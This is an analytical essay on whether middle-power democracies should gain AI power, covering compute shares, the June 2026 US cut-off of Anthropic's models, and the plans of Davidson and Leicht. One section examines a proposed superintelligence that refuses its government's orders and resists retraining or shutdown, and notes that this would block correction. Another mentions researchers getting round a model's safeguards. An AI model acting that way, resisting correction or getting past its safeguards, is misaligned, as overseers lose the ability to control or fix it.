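# Should middle-power democracies be made stronger in a world with transformative AI? The arguments for and against

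## Middle powers, transformative AI and the question at issue

Middle powers are states that have substantial economic, military or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers. Democratic examples include the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They have become a topic in AI policy because companies in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. If such models come to matter for national power as much as factories and railways once did, countries without them could fall as far behind as Qing China fell behind industrial Britain.

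Most writing on the subject is about what middle-power democracies should do for their own sake. Whether the rest of the world should want them to succeed is a separate question with a less obvious answer. Stronger middle powers might restrain a reckless or tyrannical leader, but they might also add competitors to a dangerous race.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so a system could meet it without surpassing people at everything. Large numbers of very cheap AI workers that are merely competent might be enough. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion would be a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. It is one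 possible route to superintelligence, and a slower route would give other countries more time to react.

Polarity is the number of states strong enough that no other state can simply overrule them. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world two, and a multipolar world three or more. In an essay on middle powers, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, describes the world as still bipolar but expects it to become multipolar. Helping middle powers need not change the number of poles. Britain, for example, could gain a good deal of security and income from AI and still be unable to refuse the United States anything important.

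"Middle power" has no agreed meaning. The Carnegie essay traces the idea to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, who placed such states between the great and the small and thought them strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries at the United Nations. The essay suggests that, apart from the two superpowers, most of the G20 could now qualify, including Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as Canada and Japan. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister quoted in the essay, adds a test of conduct, which is that a credible middle power is "nobody's deputy sheriff". That test matters here because, if Japan or Canada would side with Washington on every important decision, strengthening them would strengthen the American side without creating an independent centre of judgement.

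Writers on AI have tended to use "middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does not require a jurisdiction to be wealthy. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is created, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making lets it affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because both are drafting demanding duties for AI providers. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below the frontier threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which the paper borrows from Californian law.

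The debate about empowerment concerns a different group of states, those other than the United States and China that have significant influence and are also democracies. The democratic condition matters because an argument for more centres of power alone would also be an argument for strengthening Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and a seat on the UN Security Council.

### Who holds AI power now

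Compute, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of AI power to count. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts the two superpowers' combined share at around 90%.

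Newer counts go by who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share at around 11%, measured by the power capacity of the chips in gigawatts. The earlier figure of 15% measured computing performance inside China's borders, so the two figures don't show a Chinese decline. The forecast assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with a little under 70% and all middle powers together with no more than 16%.

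If global AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, a country that bought no new chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the annual AI Index, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement.

Most leading AI models come from the countries with the most chips. In 2024, by ECFR's count, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models, and all other countries combined released 13. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models and current to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. As of March 2026, the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. China has stayed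 close with a fraction of American compute, which gives some hope to others who want to follow the frontier with less, though China still has several times as much compute as any middle power.

Middle powers do have a strong position in the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Several steps in making these chips are chokepoints, meaning steps that few suppliers can perform, and take place in democracies other than the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Japanese companies are leading suppliers of silicon wafers, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography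 requires, and the equipment that applies them.

How much power this gives anybody is less clear than the list suggests. ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States also has legal control over where they go, and the Dutch government has so far used its export licences against China broadly as the United States wished. Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. Stopping supplies would also take time to have an effect, because the chips already installed would keep running, and if only new lithography machines were stopped, existing factories would keep making chips too. Still, if the world's stock really does go on growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the capacity in use a year from now will be new, and a state that can hold up new chips would have influence over most of that capacity.

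### The cut-off of June 2026

The dependence on American decisions was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026. In early April that year, Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced that roughly 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was to let them repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided that they met its security requirements. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relying on a *Financial Times* source, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

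A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model (Fortune, 2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

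A report from Amazon had alarmed the government. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic answered that several less capable models could find the same ones. American export controls had for years targeted chips and the tools for making them, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the government's order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

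Access came back in stages, beginning with a set of US organisations that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company did this at the government's request but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including global partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the step as strengthening "America's leadership in AI", in a post quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 went back to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.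 OpenAI set the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, after further government tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), concludes that much of the world can use frontier AI only as long as Washington allows it. That seems right, though the details are milder than a short summary suggests. The order named Mythos 5, whereas the foreign partners had received Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models was unaffected, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The Carnegie paper says the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release, but OpenAI calls this a "request", and the limit kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans too.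 The summer's events are therefore little evidence of a plan to pressure allies, but they do show that an American official could end foreign access overnight, without distinguishing between a German bank and a Chinese one.

### From a lead to domination

Going eighteen days without the newest model did Germany and Japan very little harm, but the more serious worry is about a period when a gap that long would matter a great deal.

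Suppose that AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up tenfold. A developer who was six months ahead then holds a lead worth five years of progress at the old pace. Whether such a lead goes on widening depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. As a toy model, let *A* be the capability of a developer's AI, and let the speed of progress depend on *A*:

$$dA/dt = kA^r$$

Suppose a rival follows the same curve a fixed number of months behind. If *r* is below 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's shrinks towards one, and the lead fades. If *r* equals 1, the ratio stays constant. If *r* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit until the model breaks down, as it must when a real process runs short of chips, electricity or ideas. A lead therefore keeps growing only if each advance helps with the next by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of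 finding new ones. Nobody has a firm estimate of *r* for AI research, and it could change from year to year.

To turn a technical lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals, the leader must also convert its software into weapons, factories or economic control before others respond. Factories take time to build, and a rival with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them. Rivals can also close much of the gap by stealing a model or training a cheaper one on its outputs (a technique called distillation).

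This whole chain is conjecture. No state has used AI to dominate the others, nobody has seen an intelligence explosion run its course, and the 2.7% American lead of March 2026 is far from decisive. If the conjecture is false, middle powers that miss out on frontier AI will be poorer and more exposed to cyberattack than they might have been. If it is true, they and everyone else outside the leading state could lose any say in how the world is run, possibly for good.

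### Four meanings of "empowering"

Proposals to strengthen middle powers differ in what they would give them, and an argument that works for one proposal may fail for another.

The most modest aim is assured access to models that others build. ECFR treats guaranteed access as necessary for gaining the economic benefits of AI and for effective protection from cyberattacks. Access is assured only if something stops the supplier from withdrawing the model, such as a treaty, a copy running in the buyer's own data centres or the prospect of retaliation. A special relationship may not be enough, since ECFR observes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Assured access could make people in middle powers safer and richer without changing the leader's position.

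Building its own models is more secure for a middle power, but far more expensive. ECFR thinks that no single middle power can probably afford to catch up, and proposes a club to share the cost. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, and the EU plans to spend €20 billion on supercomputing facilities that would hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip is counted as one H100, 100,000 chips are about 0.6% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips are worth several H100s each, so the share would be higher, but still small. If the club did reach the frontier, it would add another developer there, which would increase the risks of racing and of dangerous models being stolen.

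A middle power has leverage if it can penalize the AI leaders for ignoring it, and it does not need a frontier model to do so. This leverage comes mainly from chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort the future into four scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They judge such leverage valuable in almost all of them, and think it is most valuable where AI most threatens the standing of middle powers.

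Another option is to limit what the leaders may do, either through law, such as a treaty against certain kinds of training, or through technology, such as chips that report how their owners use them. Existing law provides little to build on. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions they covered outside the EU legally requires a developer to have its models evaluated. They also cite Anton Leicht, a sceptic of this approach, who argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative.

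A country can have one of these kinds of power and lack the others. The Netherlands has ASML but no frontier developer. France has Mistral, which is not at the frontier, and nothing in the supply chain to match ASML. Kenya has neither kind of asset but is writing strict rules for AI providers. An objection to one kind of power may also not apply to another. A person who fears that more frontier developers means more chances for somebody to build a bioweapon has a reason to oppose a European frontier model, but little reason to oppose Dutch control over lithography machines.

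### The question

The question is whether a world in which middle-power democracies keep such power is better for everyone than a world in which they lose it. "Everyone" includes Americans and Chinese, people in countries too poor or small to count as middle powers, and people not yet born. A gain for Canada therefore counts only as a gain for Canadians, unless it also affects the rest of the world. Some gains for one country can put others at risk. For example, a government that obtains its own model for finding software flaws protects its hospitals and power stations, but it also creates one more place from which criminals might steal that model.

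The case for strengthening middle powers also cannot rest on their good character. The Carnegie Endowment's essay warns against idealising them, since even those that support international cooperation do so out of self-interest, "albeit enlightened". The case depends on how a world with several independent democracies would work compared with the alternatives. The power that middle powers lose might pass to the United States alone, to the United States and China together, to a handful of companies, or to an international body that does not yet exist. A person could reasonably prefer strong middle powers to some of these outcomes but not to others.

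## The case for strengthening middle-power democracies

In May 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, published one of the few attempts to argue the case from an impartial point of view. Most of his essay is a plan by which middle powers could avoid American domination. Only at the end does he ask whether the rest of the world should want the plan to succeed. He lives in Britain, admits that this biases him, and calls his answer a brainstorm. It contains six benefits:

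- If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global, so it is safer not to depend on one country.
- Many middle-power democracies look more robust to Davidson than the American one, so a world in which they keep power may have more democracy in it.
- Middle powers would want the United States to remain a free-market democracy and would have a reason to help it do so.
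- Several countries could try out different political and legal systems and learn how to govern a society that has very advanced AI.
- Middle powers could press the United States and China to pause or slow down reckless AI development.
- Governments that bargain with one another tend to argue in terms of shared norms, so their agreements tend to reflect their more ethical values.

Davidson gives each of these benefits a few lines and no evidence, so they remain hypotheses. He also lists costs: a higher risk of war, more intense racing, weaker control over technologies such as bioweapons, and the chance that alarmed middle powers would speed up AI development themselves. The benefits also require different amounts of power. Canada can experiment with its own institutions as long as it governs itself, but to make Washington pause, it needs something that Washington would hate to lose.

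### Keeping leverage

Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, after which the United States might, for example, produce 99% of world GDP. Until then, middle powers have bargaining power, because the United States cannot be sure of beating China to superintelligence or in the burst of industrial growth that might follow. He advises middle powers to help the United States and to insist on access to frontier AI in return.

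He means access on the same commercial terms that American companies get, and comparable access for the armed forces. Military access may be harder to secure. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area, and Ukraine had no way to make him do so. Nearly four years later, the White House asked the imaging company Planet Labs to stop releasing pictures of the war in Iran, and the company complied. An army that relies on a foreign AI model could lose access to it in the same way during an operation.

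Davidson suggests several ways to make access to AI more secure. A middle power could host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access. He thinks the companies might like this because it would strengthen them against the US government, which had threatened Anthropic when the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance. A middle power could also adopt AI so widely that cutting it off would cost the companies a lot of revenue, or buy large stakes in them once they are listed on the stock market. It could support American foreign policy, so that the US gains from keeping it strong. Davidson also suggests that middle powers build factories, robots and power supplies, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. He doesn't recommend developing frontier models, because catching up looks very hard.

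The cut-off of June 2026, a few weeks after the essay came out, exposed a weakness in these guarantees. The American order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so British users would have lost Fable 5 even if a British data centre had been running it, unless Anthropic had defied its own government. A shareholder's agreement with Anthropic would not have helped either. A country that hosts the hardware is physically able to keep a model running against the owner's wishes. But a government would have to be desperate to seize an American company's servers, and a company that feared this might keep its best models at home. Wide adoption gives a country some leverage, but it also makes the country more vulnerable. A cut-off would cost the supplier some revenue, while a health service that depended on the model might stop working.

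### The option of turning to China

Middle powers gain little by supporting American policy if Washington can count on their support anyway. Davidson therefore wants them to have a believable alternative, and he thinks China is the only one, since no other country builds frontier AI. Under his proposal, if the United States withheld access to frontier AI and China offered it, middle powers would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

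The US government would certainly mind if ASML's machines went to China, but it has less reason to believe that its allies would send them there. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection, in Taiwan's case against China. The Dutch government could not redirect ASML's sales without a legal fight over American export rules.

The United States may also be trying to close off the option. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories. The draft says that governments cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, but the wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers unconnected to China.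 Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

The option's usefulness also depends on how good Chinese AI is. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now cost very little. While that lasts, a country can manage without American models, so its threat to leave is credible, but it has little need to make it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe a more dangerous future they call "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast, nobody can easily copy the best systems, and the American lead over China grows rapidly. Access to American models would then be most valuable, and China would have the least to offer as a substitute. Middle powers could still frighten Washington by offering to help China catch up, but this would mostly hurt the United States rather than help them.

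A milder threat might be easier to believe. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that a bloc of middle powers should be able to switch to open-weight models and to European chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. This would not require Japan or Germany to change sides. It would also avoid an awkward feature of Davidson's plan, which tries to preserve democracies by threatening to strengthen a one-party state. If middle powers carried out Davidson's threat, they would narrow the gap between two racing superpowers and give China more of the equipment it lacks. The world gains from the China option only if the threat alone secures access.

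### Who would receive AI's surplus

Davidson argues that access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically important indefinitely. An AI model produces little of value without complementary inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands. He supposes that most of the economic surplus from AI, meaning the value it creates beyond what it costs, will go to the owners of these inputs and not to AI companies. He adds that most of the inputs are outside the United States.

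Let *s* be the share of the surplus that goes to complementary inputs, and *f* the fraction of that share earned outside the United States. The rest of the world then receives

$$\text{share outside the US} = s \times f$$

If, for illustration, *s* is 80% and *f* is 70%, countries outside the United States receive 56% of the surplus. If both are 60%, they receive 36%, so both of Davidson's premises can be true while most of the surplus still goes to Americans. The countries outside the United States also include China. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures in the Brookings paper, and its stock of about 2 million was roughly 4.5 times Japan's. If China accounted for 30 of the 70 percentage points of *f* in the first example, the remaining countries outside the United States would share 32% of the surplus.

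The premise about AI companies depends on competition between them, which is strong so far. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) observes that the best models are close in quality and argues that rivalry therefore passes most of the new value to users. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of around 5%. Silicon Continent warns against reading much into such early figures, and a low margin can also reflect heavy spending on research. More importantly, these figures come from a time when several companies have similarly capable models. If one company pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, it could charge each customer nearly as much as its model was worth to them. The American government could also capture that value itself, by taxing foreign access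 or demanding trade concessions in return for it.

The complementary inputs must also remain scarce, and some of Davidson's examples may not. Transformative AI might replace expert know-how quite early, and robots might later replace physical labour. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht recalls that hand weavers briefly profited from cheap machine-made yarn, until the power loom arrived. He advises middle powers to avoid office services that AI can replace and to specialise in bottlenecks, things that limit how much anyone can gain from cheap intelligence, such as lithography, robotics, industrial data and factories.

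Leicht gives two reasons for the United States not to build all of this at home. The first is that AI may work mainly as a multiplier. If it makes every factory three times as productive, an ally's factories add three times as much to the American side as before, and a country in a close race with China would be foolish to do without them. The second is comparative advantage, the principle that even a country that is better at everything gains by specialising and trading for the rest. That principle guarantees that Germany will have something to sell, but not that it will get a good price. Tom Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Leicht, also notes that the United States would have an incentive to re-industrialise and cut its allies out.

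This makes the surplus argument stronger for the early years than for the long run. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and the United States needs those of its allies until it has built its own. Davidson's scenario of one country producing 99% of world GDP comes after that point. Also, if competition makes AI cheap for Canadians, they gain income but no power over the companies or the government that supply it.

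### A superintelligence that refuses orders

The other half of the plan applies if middle powers run out of leverage. If the United States were on course to dominate everyone, they would first demand a pause. Davidson thinks Washington might well refuse, and that a pause would only delay the problem. Middle powers would therefore also demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The American economy could still outgrow all others, but citizens of other countries could be free and, in absolute terms, very rich. In a more ambitious version, the United States would also commit to keep sharing frontier AI.

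The proposal is meant to solve a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them can't be relied on to keep it once its power has grown. An American president could sincerely promise to respect Canadian independence, and a successor who no longer needed Canada could break that promise without consequence. An AI that ran the armed forces and refused orders to violate that independence would remove this option. Davidson argues that the United States would lose little, since seizing control of other nations is not an important goal of its own. That may be too trusting, because a dominant power might, as Reed suggests, want a weaker country's land or resources, or a military base there.

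But the refusal is binding only if every attempt by the government to overturn it would fail, whether by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or sending soldiers to destroy the data centres. An AI that could defeat all of these attempts would be the country's real ruler, as Davidson accepts. The United States would have to hand over military and political power permanently. He expects this to be deeply unpopular with Americans, who might think it insane.

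People elsewhere should worry about it too. If the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, the safeguards that stopped a president from invading Canada would also stop anyone from correcting the mistake. Canadians would suffer along with everyone else. Somebody would also have to define "interfere" in advance. Invasion is a clear case, but buying up a country's main companies or swaying its elections with very persuasive AI is not, and in doubtful cases the AI would decide.

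Whether the hand-off counts against the proposal depends on what would happen without it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews an AI industry dispute over plans to let AIs take charge. The safety researcher Jan Leike disowns the idea and his fellow researcher Boaz Barak wants people to keep control, but Mowshowitz doubts that anybody has a stable alternative apart from not building superintelligence. If he is right, and people build it anyway, power will pass to AI with or without a demand from Japan or Britain. Davidson's proposal would then give up much less, and the main open question would be whether the AI has any obligations to people outside the United States. But if human control is feasible, the proposal gives up something of enormous value.

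The hand-off would also be hard to verify. Foreign inspectors might confirm how a company trained a model, and tests might show that it refuses to plan an invasion. But the inspectors still wouldn't know whether a determined government, with soldiers and other AIs on its side, could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. The inspectors would also need to know that there was no second, more obedient model somewhere else. Davidson thinks that in practice the hand-off would be gradual, with no clear point at which people could no longer take back control. If so, other countries wouldn't know when they could relax.

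Davidson has also proposed a time-limited version, in which the superintelligence would refuse to help crush middle powers for the next two years. That might be long enough to get through an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Further progress would then require more chips, so control over the chip supply chain would again be a source of power. The time limit removes the worst feature of the original proposal, since people could correct the AI afterwards, but it doesn't make verification any easier during the two years. The proposal also depends on the supply chain still mattering when the limit expires. A government that knows the expiry date can plan for it, and if research had sped up tenfold, two years might be long enough for the United States to learn how to make its own lithography machines.

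Middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so Davidson urges them to start early with smaller demands. They could ask to see the specifications that govern how the American government's AIs behave, and argue that powerful military AI should obey international law. These requests are modest enough to be realistic, and they would be worth making even if the rest of the plan failed, because Americans also have an interest in knowing what instructions their government's AIs follow.

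### A frontier model of their own

Leicht has costed the option that Davidson rejects. After the June cut-off, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated what it would take for a group of democracies to build a frontier model together. His reasoning is that if frontier AI really is decisive, and the United States really is unreliable, then a country either owns such a system or is at the mercy of those who do. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. His separate items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

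| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters on side, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Repurposed and rented computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
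| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht estimates the total at $125 billion a year. He says he is no expert on chips and could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Five American companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, but much of that is for serving billions of users, which the project would not have to do at first. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

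Securing American technology is probably harder than finding the money. The project would need American chips and, to begin with, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. Leicht therefore proposes what he calls a coercion shield. If the United States blocked the chips, the coalition would hold back lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants many customers, would then have a strong reason to lobby on the coalition's behalf. He admits that this would use up the middle powers' best leverage. If they use their hold on the supply chain to protect their own project, they can't also use it to get the guaranteed access that Davidson wants.

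Washington could also try to split the coalition. Leicht imagines it offering Britain huge data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. He would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia, leave the door open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, and have members irrevocably commit most of their resources. In the interview with Reed, he adds that the United States could retaliate in areas unrelated to AI, for example by sharing less intelligence with Europe, and that no clever AI policy would protect against that.

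Leicht doesn't believe governments will do it, and he estimates that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the price. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but complains that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. That is a little unfair, because Leicht prefers a cheaper plan. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht (2026) recommends that countries sign import deals with several suppliers of frontier AI and keep less advanced models of their own in reserve.

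### Pooling on a smaller scale

The choice between these plans depends on how much a country would lose by falling behind. That loss differs across the four scenarios of Winter-Levy and his co-authors, which combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap between the best models and the cheap ones. The scenarios are called "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". Speed and gap are connected, because progress that comes from ever more computing power is likely to be fast and to favour whoever is in the lead.

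If the gap stays small, a half-trillion-dollar project would be a waste, because a country could download a model nearly as good. If the gap is large and progress is slow, a coalition would have time to catch up. If the gap is large and progress is fast, a coalition would have the strongest motive to build a frontier model but the worst odds of success. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers will never close the gap. In that case, a position in the supply chain is worth more than a model that arrives two years late. No government knows yet which of these situations it is in, which is a reason to prefer assets that are useful in several of them.

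Brookings proposes this kind of pooling, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and research on base models, and each would control how it uses the results. The effort would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers may care more about who legally controls a system than about its price. Governments could support it through purchases they already make. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, while the EU's latest tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money. Members still wouldn't be independent. Noetra, the Japanese robotics-AI venture that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

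Davidson and Leicht both rely on middle powers using their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure. Brookings rejects this tactic too, arguing that it would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid and that mutual dependence should be a reason for restraint on all sides. That is sensible advice if Washington weighs the harm a confrontation would do to American interests. Leicht thinks the present administration does not, and that no degree of interdependence really binds it. The June order partly supports him, because the government issued it despite the obvious harm to American companies' foreign business, although it lifted the order within three weeks.

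ECFR's proposed club would bet partly on new research directions, such as AI for robots, hoping that a breakthrough would make the frontier cheaper to reach. Leicht thinks these bets are unlikely to succeed. If a better method exists, he expects an American company with far more computing power to find it first.

### Whose interest these plans serve

Few of these authors are trying to show that stronger middle powers would make the world better off. ECFR's aims include European competitiveness, and Brookings wants middle powers to keep their freedom of choice. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments on how to protect their own position. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereign AI strategies as those that let a country develop and use AI "in line with national interests". Davidson's plan is also written from the middle powers'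 point of view, and only his list of benefits and drawbacks takes a wider one. This literature is therefore good evidence about what middle powers could do, but weak evidence about whether others should hope they succeed.

Leicht also writes mostly about national interests, and has criticised AI-safety advocates for asking middle powers to pursue global governance instead. But he gives some reasons that concern everybody. In *The Awareness Gap*, he argues that reorderings of the world economy have repeatedly created geopolitical danger, and that one driven by AI would be unusually fast and forceful. A Germany or Japan that suddenly found itself powerless might do something reckless. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr start from a global aim. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want middle powers to let AI companies into their combined markets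 only if the companies accept safety testing and independent audits.

A plan that a middle power adopts out of self-interest can still benefit the rest of the world. For example, a European frontier model would give people everywhere a democratic source of advanced AI that no American official could switch off, though it would also add to the risk of racing to develop AI.

### Allies and American democracy

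Davidson calls one benefit of strengthening middle powers "Improve the US". If it is real, it matters a great deal, because Americans would share in it and because the United States is the country most likely to dominate the others. He argues that middle powers have an interest in a free market in the United States, because competition among several American AI companies for their business keeps access cheap. They also have an interest in American elections and courts, because they expect a democratic United States to be a more dependable ally of other democracies.

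Middle-power democracies would need some means of acting on this interest, and the most plausible is through their ties to American companies. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad, and has data centres there, is harder for its own government to threaten, which is why Davidson thinks AI companies would welcome foreign hosts. Leicht expects Nvidia to defend allied customers in Washington for similar commercial reasons. If an American government tried to bring the whole AI industry under its personal control, companies with strong foreign partners could resist more easily than companies with a single powerful customer at home. Allied governments could also act directly, by making their cooperation depend on respect for elections and the law.

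Dependent allies may instead placate whoever governs the United States. A health minister whose hospitals run on American AI would risk losing access by criticizing a president who was undermining the courts, and would lose nothing in the short run by staying silent. An authoritarian United States that sold its models to everyone would be a more convenient supplier than a democratic one that kept them for itself, and the government that cut off foreigners in June 2026 was an elected one. Davidson's plan makes the problem worse by having middle powers support American foreign policy diplomatically and militarily. Unless they made that support conditional on the president's conduct at home, they would strengthen even a president who was dismantling American democracy.

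There appears to be no direct study of how dependence on AI affects an ally's willingness to criticise, but the nearest evidence supports the objection. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), a column on the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Gideon Rachman calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Brookings notes that Japan, South Korea and eventually the EU all joined Pax Silica despite rapidly growing doubts about American trustworthiness, because they had built no framework of their own. It also warns them against abandoning every independent project for fear of looking anti-American. Governments that hesitate to build a shared computing centre for that reason are unlikely to criticise Washington over its elections.

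All allies would gain if the United States stayed democratic, but any that criticised the US government would face retaliation alone. Washington could reward those that stayed quiet with better access, much as Leicht imagines it buying Britain out of a pooled project. If allies did act together, an American president could present their demands as foreign interference and use them to discredit the domestic opposition.

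These objections apply most strongly to countries that have access to American AI but no leverage of their own. A country that controls a chokepoint, has a tolerable substitute model and can rely on its partners can risk angering its supplier. The argument about improving the United States is therefore a reason to give middle powers leverage, but it gives little support to plans that only offer them access in exchange for loyalty. Even with leverage, a government would be tempted to use it in negotiations over tariffs or chip supplies before using it to defend the independence of American judges.

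Other strong democracies might do more good as places people can move to than through diplomatic pressure. If Canada or Europe had a serious AI project, American researchers and investors who feared their own government could leave, and a US president who wanted to keep them would have some reason to treat them well. This would work only up to a point, because the US government could make it harder for researchers to leave, and most of the world's AI chips would stay in the United States.

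## The case for keeping power over advanced AI in few hands

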